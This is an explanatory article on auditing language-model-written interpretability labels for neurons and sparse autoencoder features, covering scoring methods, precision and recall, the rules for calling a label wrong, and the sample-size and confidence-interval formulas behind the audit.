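# Statistical auditing of automatically generated interpretability labels

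## What are machine-generated labels, and what does an audit of them claim?

A machine-generated label is a short description, written by a language model, of what a small part of another model responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now produce hundreds of thousands of these labels, and sometimes millions, far more than anyone can check. In a statistical audit, an auditor draws a modest number of labels at random, checks each one carefully, and uses the results to calculate how large the share of wrong labels in the whole collection could be.

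### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It has a single value for each token, called its activation, and it "fires" on tokens where that value is high. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, each with 6,400 neurons in its MLP block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 307,200.

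Many neurons are hard to label because they don't respond to just one recognisable thing. A neuron that fires on several unrelated kinds of text is called "polysemantic". The usual hypothesis, described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that a network can represent more things than it has dimensions, as long as each is active only rarely, and that each thing therefore ends up spread across several neurons.

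A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-part network meant to undo the smearing. The encoder takes the model's activations at one point, a vector h, and produces a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the original as h ≈ b + Dz, where b is a constant offset and D is a dictionary with one direction for each entry of z. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt vector comes close to h while z stays sparse. Each direction in D is a feature, and its entry in z is the feature's activation. (Some papers say "latent" instead, because "feature" has many other meanings.) *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about 262,000 entries, with fewer than 60 features active at once.

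Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features tend to score better than labels for neurons. It is still an open question whether SAE features are the right units for understanding a network. An audit of labels can't settle this, because the auditor takes the units as given and checks only their descriptions.

### How a label gets written and scored

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. According to Lee and colleagues, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, the team then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations, with the activation values written next to the tokens. (*Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes on the same work by Atkinson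 and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20, so anyone repeating the procedure would need to check the counts.) GPT-4, the explainer, wrote a phrase describing what the tokens that activated the neuron seemed to have in common. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one such phrase, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

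The second half of the loop tests the label. A scorer, in this case GPT-4 again, receives the label and some new text but no activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. If the predictions track the real activations, the label gets a high score.

This was expensive, and SAE dictionaries made it more so. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. It estimated that its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the mature version of the pipeline, Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens of text and showed the explainer 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long. When the excerpts come from the top of a feature's activation range, the labels are short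 and specific but miss its weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range produce labels that cover more but are sometimes too vague to mean much.

Three scores are in common use.

Simulation is the original scoring method. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, pooled across all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers usually compute it on a "top-and-random" mix of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the published GPT-2 XL scores used five excerpts where the neuron activated most strongly and five random ones.

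Detection is an easier task, in which the scorer reads a whole excerpt and says whether the feature fires anywhere in it. EleutherAI used 50 excerpts on which the feature fired, spread evenly over its activation range, and 20 on which it did not.

Fuzzing again works at the level of tokens, but the answers are still yes or no. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI took 70 firing excerpts per feature and deliberately marked the wrong tokens in 20 of them. A common summary for both detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases that the scorer accepts and the share of false cases that it rejects. A scorer that always says yes gets 0.5.

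Different scoring methods can rate the same label differently. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The broad label can still get a high simulation score. A scorer using it predicts that the feature fires on every "stop", which is right wherever the feature does fire, and the test text may contain few uses of the word where that prediction is wrong.

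### Why a score on every label is not an audit

OpenAI published a label and a score for all 307,200 neurons, but there is still reason to audit a sample of them. GPT-4 wrote the labels and made the predictions behind the scores, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the labels and the scores. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that went with the paper, reports that the vast majority of the labels score poorly. It also reports that over 1,000 score at least 0.8, which means that "according to GPT‑4" they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

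The test items can also be flawed. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. The excerpts were 17-token windows cut around the point of strongest activation, so the token that should be marked was nearly always the middle one. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The runs did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code, and the gap depends partly on that reconstruction. With the false marks placed at random, the rule gets 0.880, which is no longer clearly ahead. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items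 where it gave the wrong answer (16 per scorer). Still, a high score on items like these is weak evidence about a label if a rule that ignores the label can also score highly.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They cite a comparison in which trained and randomised language models received similar aggregate scores in several settings, so an average score may reveal little about what a model has learned.

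None of this makes the scores worthless. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against text, the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. That is good enough for sorting labels into a rough order. (Among the top-scoring GPT-2 XL labels even the order looks doubtful, as Huang and colleagues found.)

Even much higher simulation scores would not show how many labels are wrong. Each score is a correlation, so the average of 0.147 that Atkinson and Feucht report for the neurons of layer 10 cannot be converted directly into an error rate. That would require choosing a cut-off and showing that labels above it are mostly right and labels below it mostly wrong. A low score might come from a bad label, a weak scorer, or a neuron that has no short description. Telling these apart requires checking some of the labels by other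 means, and it makes sense to choose them so that the result holds for the rest.

### The steps of an audit

An audit estimates the label error rate, p, which is the share of all labels in the audited set that are wrong under a stated rule. Suppose an auditor draws 400 labels at random from those of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, checks them all, and finds 28 wrong. The arithmetic throughout uses this example, which is invented apart from the size of the network.

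The auditor fixes the labels and the rule for calling one wrong before drawing a sample. Sharkey and colleagues argue that such descriptions are hypotheses until validated, and researchers revise hypotheses. But if the explainer rewrites its labels during the audit, the 400 labels already drawn are a sample from a set that no longer exists.

The auditor next needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw the sample. For GPT-2 XL, this is every pair of layer and neuron indices, because OpenAI organized its data by those indices, as the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms shows. The frame is harder to define for an SAE because some features may never fire, which leaves the explainer nothing to describe. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% never fired in 10 million tokens of general web text, but only 1% never fired on text closer to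 the model's training data. The auditor has to decide whether to include features that never fire, and which text to use to identify them.

The sampling frame also limits what the result can cover. Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random, but only from the roughly 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, five medical experts tested labels for 30 neurons drawn at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The paper reports that the experts' pooled judgement was right on 27 of 30 passages. That is a good result for those 60 neurons, but it gives no estimate for the rest.

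The auditor then draws a simple random sample, in which every set of 400 labels from the frame has the same chance of selection. In practice, the auditor uses a random number generator instead of browsing for labels. For one of their experiments, Lee and colleagues took 20 random neurons from each of the 48 layers. Every neuron had an equal chance of selection, but a set with 21 from one layer was impossible. This made it a stratified sample, not a simple random one, so the usual formulas need adjusting.

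A checker, either a person or another model, marks each label in the sample right or wrong. Labels that are tedious or confusing to check have to stay in the sample because they are probably not a random subset of it.

The last step is to compute a bound on p.

### What the confidence level means

In the invented audit, 28 of 400 labels are wrong, so the estimate of p is 7%. A second draw of 400 from the same frame might turn up 23 wrong labels, or 34, even though p had not changed. The margin is how far the estimate may lie from p because of this random variation. At a confidence level of 95%, it is about 2.5 percentage points here (the formula is covered under sample size). The auditor therefore reports that p lies between roughly 4.5% and 9.5%, or between about 14,000 and 29,000 wrong labels in the whole network. An auditor who cares only about how high the error rate might be can report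 a single upper limit instead.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the auditor repeated the audit a thousand times on the same labels with the same rule, drawing a fresh 400 and computing a new interval each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain p. Any one of them, such as the interval from 4.5% to 9.5%, either contains p or doesn't, and the auditor can't tell which from the sample alone. Saying that p has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval would require some prior view about p, which the procedure does not use.

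An auditor who draws three samples and publishes only the most flattering result can no longer claim 95% confidence, because intervals chosen this way miss p more often.

The confidence level also does not apply to any particular label. After the audit, 306,800 labels remain unchecked, and the auditor knows roughly how many of them are wrong but not which ones.

### Sampling labels and sampling inputs

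Each verdict on a label rests on a sample of inputs, called the probing set. A label describes how a neuron behaves on text in general, but the checker can compare it with the neuron's activations on only a limited number of inputs. An audit therefore involves two samples, the labels chosen for checking and the inputs chosen to check each one.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples at both levels, features and excerpts. For each SAE, the researchers drew 100 active features at random and tested each label on up to 50 excerpts where the feature fired and 50 random ones where it did not. They also tested the 100 features whose removal damaged the model most, but those were chosen by rank, so the results don't carry over to other features. For the random features of a single SAE, the sample size for estimating p is 100, even though there are as many as 10,000 excerpts.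 All the excerpts for one feature test the same label, so a thousand more would settle the verdict on that label but provide no information about the others.

Checking more labels also can't make up for testing each one on too few inputs. The overly narrow label for EleutherAI's "stop" feature, for example, would pass if the checker's excerpts happened to include "don't stop" but never "won't stop". An auditor who checks thousands of labels on so few inputs will get a small margin of error, but it will apply to the share of labels that fail a weak test, which may be well below the share that would fail a thorough one. In the invented audit, the 2.5-point margin accounts for chance in drawing the 400 labels from the 307,200, but not for the choice of inputs behind the 28 verdicts of "wrong" and the 372 of "right".

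## When does a label count as wrong?

The count of 28 wrong labels in the invented audit depends on the rule for calling a label wrong. Until the auditor chooses that rule, p is undefined. The auditor has to specify when a neuron counts as firing, how the checker decides whether a label applies to a text, which texts make up the probing set, and how bad the mismatch must be before the label fails. Changing any of these can move p by more than the 2.5-point sampling margin.

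### Precision and recall

A neuron can fire on text that its label doesn't cover, and it can stay silent on text that the label does cover. Let F be the inputs in the probing set on which the neuron fires, and L the inputs to which the label applies. Then

precision = |F ∩ L| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ L| / |L|

Precision measures how often the label applies when the neuron fires. It is low when the label is too narrow or describes only one of several things the neuron responds to. Recall measures how often the neuron fires when the label applies. It is low when the label is too broad. The two names often cause confusion because some researchers treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing, which swaps them. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "recall" for what is defined here as precision.

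One of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues examined has the label "days of the week". It fires on weekdays that follow the word "on", but can fail to fire on other weekdays. It also fires on "Google" or "Facebook" after "on". The paper gives no counts for this neuron, so consider an invented example in which 100 excerpts mention a weekday, 60 of them after "on", and another 20 contain "on Google" or "on Facebook". The neuron fires on those 80 excerpts and no others. Precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and recall is 60/100, or 0.60. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.67.

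| Rule for passing the label | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the five strongest activations (all weekdays, say) | 5 of 5 | right |
| Precision of at least 0.7 | 0.75 | right |
| Recall of at least 0.7 | 0.60 | wrong |
| F1 of at least 0.7 | 0.67 | wrong |

If the checker in the invented audit had looked only at precision, labels like this one would be among the 372 marked right. If one in ten of those had the same fault, counting low recall as an error too would add about 37 wrong labels and raise the estimate of p from 7% to 16%.

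### What the strongest activations hide

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, people most often check a label by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most and judging whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, and only for the neuron's strongest activations. It leaves out text that activates the neuron weakly. It also leaves out text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, so a label can be far too broad and still pass.

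Adding five random excerpts, as OpenAI's simulation score did, does little to expose a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, recall is 0.5, but only a random excerpt could expose the error. If a fraction q of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or roughly 5q for small q. With q at one in a thousand, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time.

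Another problem is that people easily find patterns in top examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 coordinates of the model's final layer and each of 33 random directions. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie far along almost any direction seem to have something in common. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different body of text.

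### The "all and only" test

Huang and colleagues treated a label as the claim that the neuron fires on every string the label describes and no others. They tested 300 labels drawn from the top-scoring ones for GPT-2 XL against this standard.

To test the "all" half, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and write a sentence around each, then recorded whether the neuron fired on them. To test the "only" half, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, then had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and dropped the faulty and ambiguous ones.

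Mean recall was 0.64, mean precision was 0.50 (the paper has the names reversed), and mean F1 was 0.56. So the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that their labels covered, and about half of the text they did fire on fell outside the label. The labels still carried some information, since the same labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero. OpenAI's score did not identify the better labels. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, though every score was between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

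These 300 labels show how much depends on the rule. If a label is right when it scores at least 0.8, none of them is wrong. Now suppose that a label needs a precision of at least 0.7, and take 0.50 as the mean precision over the 300. If a share s of the labels reached 0.7, the mean would be at least 0.7s, so s can't be much above 0.71. More than a quarter of the labels must therefore fail. The sampling margin for 300 labels is under 6 points at 95% confidence, whatever the error rate. (It follows that 7% would be a surprisingly low result for a real audit of GPT-2 XL under a rule like this. The invented 28 are there for the arithmetic.)

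The test put the labels at a disadvantage by counting any activation above zero as firing, however faint. A higher threshold would probably raise precision, although it could only lower recall.

A neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on adjectives meaning big or major. The researchers inspected 100 labels whose neurons fired on text the label didn't describe, and at least 6 involved opposites like this. In most cases, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label.

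### The intervention test

A neuron can fire on years without the model using it to handle years. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses particular neurons by swapping their activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would run the model on that prompt again, but with the chosen neurons set to their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, its answer should change to 2001.

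The researchers grouped neurons whose labels shared a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and ran 256 pairs of prompts for each task. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the relevant label, by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, and at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. Labels did better than random for numbers, but still far worse than the ranking by activations. The researchers found no neuron that could change the answer by itself on any task.

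That result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to edit a model, but it can't be converted into a value of p, because the test scored groups of neurons rather than individual labels. Also, a label such as "fires when referring to movies" doesn't describe the neuron's effect on the output. An auditor should fail labels on causal grounds only if they make causal claims or if their users will treat them as causal claims.

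### Later labels

These results concern labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of a 2019 model. Later results are mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write and score the labels. The features' activations were significantly easier to predict from their labels than the neurons' were. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE features were harder to describe well than MLP neurons. The two studies used different models and measures, so I don't think either settles the matter.

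Puri and colleagues also looked at newer labels for a random sample of neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1. Many labels with high simulation scores had low "purity", a measure close to precision that falls when unrelated text also produces strong activations. The top tenth by simulation score had lower average purity than the sample as a whole. So the gap that Huang and colleagues found between score and fit persists with better explainers.

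*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared labels written from a feature's top-activating inputs with labels written from its effect on the output. The input-based labels were generally better at predicting what activates the feature, and the output-based labels were generally better at predicting what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. Combining the two sources gave the best results on both tests. The pass marks were lenient, though. A label passed the input test if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones, so a label unrelated to the feature would pass about half the time.

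### Which measures fall when a label gets worse?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of fit by deliberately corrupting good labels. They represented each label as a list of yes-or-no marks, one per input, for whether its concept is present. In the Missing Labels test, they changed each yes to a no with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels test, they changed randomly chosen no marks to yes until there were roughly twice as many yes marks, which imitates a label that is too broad.

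A measure of fit should fall in both tests. The researchers counted a fall if the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by more than 0.001. To pass, a measure had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated ones. The percentages here are for the real neurons.

| Measure | Falls when yeses are halved | Falls when yeses are doubled | Passes |
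|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |

Three other measures passed: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (|F ∩ L| / |F ∪ L|).

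The failure of balanced accuracy matters because it is commonly used to summarize detection and fuzzing results, and most neurons and features fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 input in 1,000 and has a perfect label. Broadening the label to match twice as many inputs adds 1 false positive for every 999 inputs on which the neuron is silent. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while precision falls from 1 to 0.5.

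The failure of top-and-random correlation is an even bigger problem, because OpenAI used it to score the GPT-2 XL labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated correct labels from incorrect ones on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

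The researchers present these tests as a minimum, so a measure that passes them may still be inadequate. In an audit, a simple alternative to a single combined score is to set separate minimums for precision and recall. F1 lets a good value of one make up for a poor value of the other. A label with perfect precision and a recall of 0.54 still reaches an F1 of 0.70. With a recall minimum above 0.54, the label would fail, and the audit would record low recall as the reason.

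### When does a neuron count as firing?

Huang and colleagues used an activation threshold of zero. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) marked tokens for their explainer only if the activation was above 10% of the feature's maximum. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal, as Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler show for an image classifier in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. Their "error margin" is the share of images without the labelled concept that still activate the neuron. For a neuron labelled "buffet", it was 32.7% with a threshold of zero, 12.4% at a fifth of the neuron's maximum activation, and 0.8% at three fifths.

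The 12.4% error margin is a false-positive rate, the share of images without a buffet that push the neuron past the lower of those two non-zero thresholds. Dalal and colleagues read it as meaning that "buffet" is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time when the neuron passes that threshold, but how often the label is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 show a buffet, and all 100 activate the neuron. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 activate it too. Precision is then 100/1,325, or about 8%, so the label is wrong for about 92% of the images that activate the neuron. The error margin for "buffet" also rose from 12.4% to 25.8% when they switched to a second set of images, although the margins for many other concepts fell.

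The choice of text matters for language models as well. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 features per experiment with fresh random draws of example text. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For simulation scores it was essentially none. Average scores held fairly steady from one text collection to another, so two auditors with different probing sets might report a similar p and still disagree about which labels are wrong. The rule should name the probing set, and the set should contain none of the text from which the explainer wrote the labels. (How large it has to be is a separate question.)

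### Features that miss their own concept

Low recall does not always mean the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something like recall without using labels. They showed a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fired, had it write 10 similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new excerpts that made the feature fire.

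Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 apparently clear features, those with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6.1%) fail if the cut-off is a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) fail if it is 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity fell with dictionary width, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million.

The generated texts may not have been similar enough to the real examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that had activated it. These raters judged 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, against 83% for held-out real examples. The sample of features is less convincing, because the researchers left out rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened excerpts, which removed 79% of the features in the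 million-feature SAEs. The results describe the common, simple features that remained.

### Rules for the awkward cases

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The label should cover all of them, so the checker computes precision over everything that makes the neuron fire. If a neuron fires equally often on cooking terms and on legal citations, the label "cooking terms" has a precision of 0.5 and fails a minimum of 0.7, while "cooking terms or legal citations" can pass. Puri and colleagues likewise accept that a feature may encode unrelated topics, as long as its description covers them. The auditor needs to limit the label's length, or a label could pass by listing everything.

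A label that is true but too broad is wrong if its recall is below the minimum. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled on Neuronpedia as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label never activated the feature, which responds to the Dart programming language. Dart is used for web development, so someone reading only the top examples could easily approve the label. The checker therefore has to test texts from the whole range of the label.

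Vague labels are harder to judge. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", and others are like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes one remedy, a structured language for writing labels. When a label is vague, the checker should write down its possible readings before seeing any activations and fail it only if every reading fails. The auditor should also report how many labels passed on one reading and failed on another, since a stricter rule would count those as wrong.

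Precision is undefined for a feature that never fires, because the formula divides by zero. If the explainer had nothing to describe, the auditor should leave the feature out of the sampling frame and report how many were left out. This choice can change p by more than the sampling margin. If 15% of a dictionary never fires and 7% of the other labels are wrong, counting the features that never fire as errors would raise p from 7% to 21%. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate features previously thought dead. So if a feature has a label but doesn't fire on the probing set, the checker should try more texts that fit the label. If it doesn't fire on those either, recall is zero and the label is wrong.

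Finally, some units have no correct short label. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that every neuron has a single correct description, and some of the insensitive features that Tian and colleagues found may be of this kind, firing on one text but not on another that people can't tell apart from it. A label for such a unit still counts as wrong if it fails the rule, because p describes the labels and this one would mislead a reader. To estimate roughly how many errors a better explainer could avoid, the auditor can have a person try to write a better label for each failure and report how often that worked. A label of "no clear pattern" makes no prediction that could fail. The auditor needs to exclude these labels from p and count them separately, since otherwise an explainer could bring its error rate to zero by never describing anything.

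## How many labels must be checked for a given confidence and margin?

Once the auditor has fixed the rule, each of the 307,200 labels in the invented audit is either right or wrong, including the many that nobody has checked. If we assume for now that the checker never makes a mistake, the only remaining uncertainty comes from which labels happen to be sampled, and the auditor can reduce it by checking more of them.

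### How many errors turn up in a random draw

Let N be the number of labels in the frame and M the number of wrong ones, so that p = M/N. A simple random sample of n labels contains exactly x wrong ones with probability

Pr(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples with x wrong labels and n − x right ones, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. If 7% of the labels are wrong, M is 21,504, and a draw of 400 contains 28 wrong labels on average. About 96% of draws contain between 18 and 38.

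*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) stresses that in this model the items are fixed and only the order in which they are drawn is random. The formula therefore holds even if some neurons resemble each other.

When n is a small part of N, the simpler binomial distribution is almost identical:

Pr(X = x) ≈ C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The binomial model assumes that the auditor puts each label back before drawing the next. With 400 draws from 307,200 labels, the auditor would draw some label more than once in only about 23% of audits, so putting labels back makes little difference.

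### Two formulas for the sample size

For a moderately large n, the estimate of p follows a roughly normal curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Setting the margin ε equal to z standard deviations, with z = 1.96, and solving for n gives

n = z² · p(1 − p) / ε²

The formula depends on p, which the auditor doesn't know yet. The cautious choice is p = 1/2, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that gives 385 labels. An auditor who expects p to be near 7% could check just 101, but if p turned out to be 20%, the margin would be nearly 8 points.

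Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normal curve altogether. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the verdicts, with 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For any positive λ, the chance that the estimate is too high by at least ε is at most the expected value of exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) divided by exp(λnε). Each verdict contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8) to the expected value, because it can only lie between 0 and 1. The bound is tightest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Counting errors in both directions,

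Pr(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

If the auditor accepts a chance δ of missing the margin ε, solving for the number of labels n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05 and n is 738.

This derivation multiplies the factors together as if the draws were independent, but they are dependent when the auditor samples labels without replacement. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts, Hoeffding showed in 1963 that the expected value of a continuous convex function of the sum is never larger without replacement than with it. The exponential is continuous and convex, so the bound still holds.

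| Margin | Confidence | Normal, p near 7% | Normal, any p | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95% | 101 | 385 | 738 |
| 2.5 points | 95% | 401 | 1,537 | 2,952 |
| 2.5 points | 99% | 692 | 2,654 | 4,239 |
| 1 point | 95% | 2,501 | 9,604 | 18,445 |

Halving the margin quadruples the work, whichever formula the auditor uses. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% is much cheaper.

In the first row, Hoeffding's bound requires 738 labels, 353 more than the normal formula. Hoeffding's bound holds for every n and every p, while the normal formula is an approximation and can fall slightly short of the target confidence. When p is exactly 1/2, the estimate lands within 5 points of p about 94.7% of the time with 385 labels and about 99.3% of the time with 738, so most of the extra labels raise the confidence beyond the 95% required. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the exact methods described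 below give the same kind of guarantee with less checking. Hoeffding's bound is more useful when the checker gives each label a grade between 0 and 1, such as its recall, and the auditor wants to bound the average, which the binomial formulas can't do.

### Why the size of the network hardly matters

Neither formula includes N, so a network with more neurons does not need a larger sample. After 399 draws from the 307,200 labels, the share of wrong labels among the rest can have changed by at most about 0.13 percentage points, so the 400th draw has nearly the same chance of picking a wrong label as the first. In a network ten times larger, those chances would be even closer.

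The exact hypergeometric variance is the binomial variance multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), the finite population correction. For 400 labels out of 307,200, the correction is 0.9987, which reduces the margin from 2.500 points to 2.499. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive a version of Hoeffding's interval that takes advantage of sampling without replacement, but find the gain negligible when n is at most about the square root of N, which is 554 here.

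The correction matters for small frames. A 5-point margin requires 385 labels without the correction, but 384 for the whole of GPT-2 XL, 363 for a single layer of 6,400 neurons, and 278 for a set of 1,000. An auditor who wants the same margin for each of the 48 layers must check 363 labels per layer, or 17,424 in total. The number of labels an audit needs therefore depends much more on how many separate claims it has to support than on how many neurons there are.

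### Intervals when errors are few

After the audit, the auditor uses the count of wrong labels to calculate a confidence interval for the error rate. The 95% interval in most textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of errors and n is the number of labels checked. For 28 wrong labels in 400, it runs from 4.5% to 9.5%, the rough figures given earlier.

The formula's weakness is that it uses the estimated error rate p̂ under the square root in place of the true rate p. A sample that happens to contain too few errors therefore makes both the estimate and the margin too small. If the sample contains no errors, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean the auditor had proved every label right.

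Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains p when p = 0.5%, an example of the small defect rates common in industrial quality control. The nominal 95% interval contains p 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper limit of their intervals is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% for 591 items and just below it for 592, so at 592 items these intervals no longer contain p.

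Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of the problem when they simulated tests of language models with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but puts p itself back under the square root. It consists of every p for which the observed p̂ lies within z standard deviations, |p̂ − p| ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, with the solutions

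[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the invented audit, the interval is centred on 7.4% with a half-width of 2.5 points, so it runs from 4.9% to 9.9%, or from roughly 15,000 to 30,500 wrong labels in the whole network. It extends further above the estimate of 7% than below it, because when a sample has few errors, there is more room for p to be above the sample's error rate than below it.

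The 1934 Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of 28 or fewer errors, and its lower limit is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of 28 or more. For binomial draws, the interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever its value.

| Method (95%) | 28 wrong in 400 | 0 wrong in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 4.5% to 9.5% | 0% to 0% |
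| Wilson | 4.9% to 9.9% | 0% to 0.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.7% to 10.0% | 0% to 0.92% |
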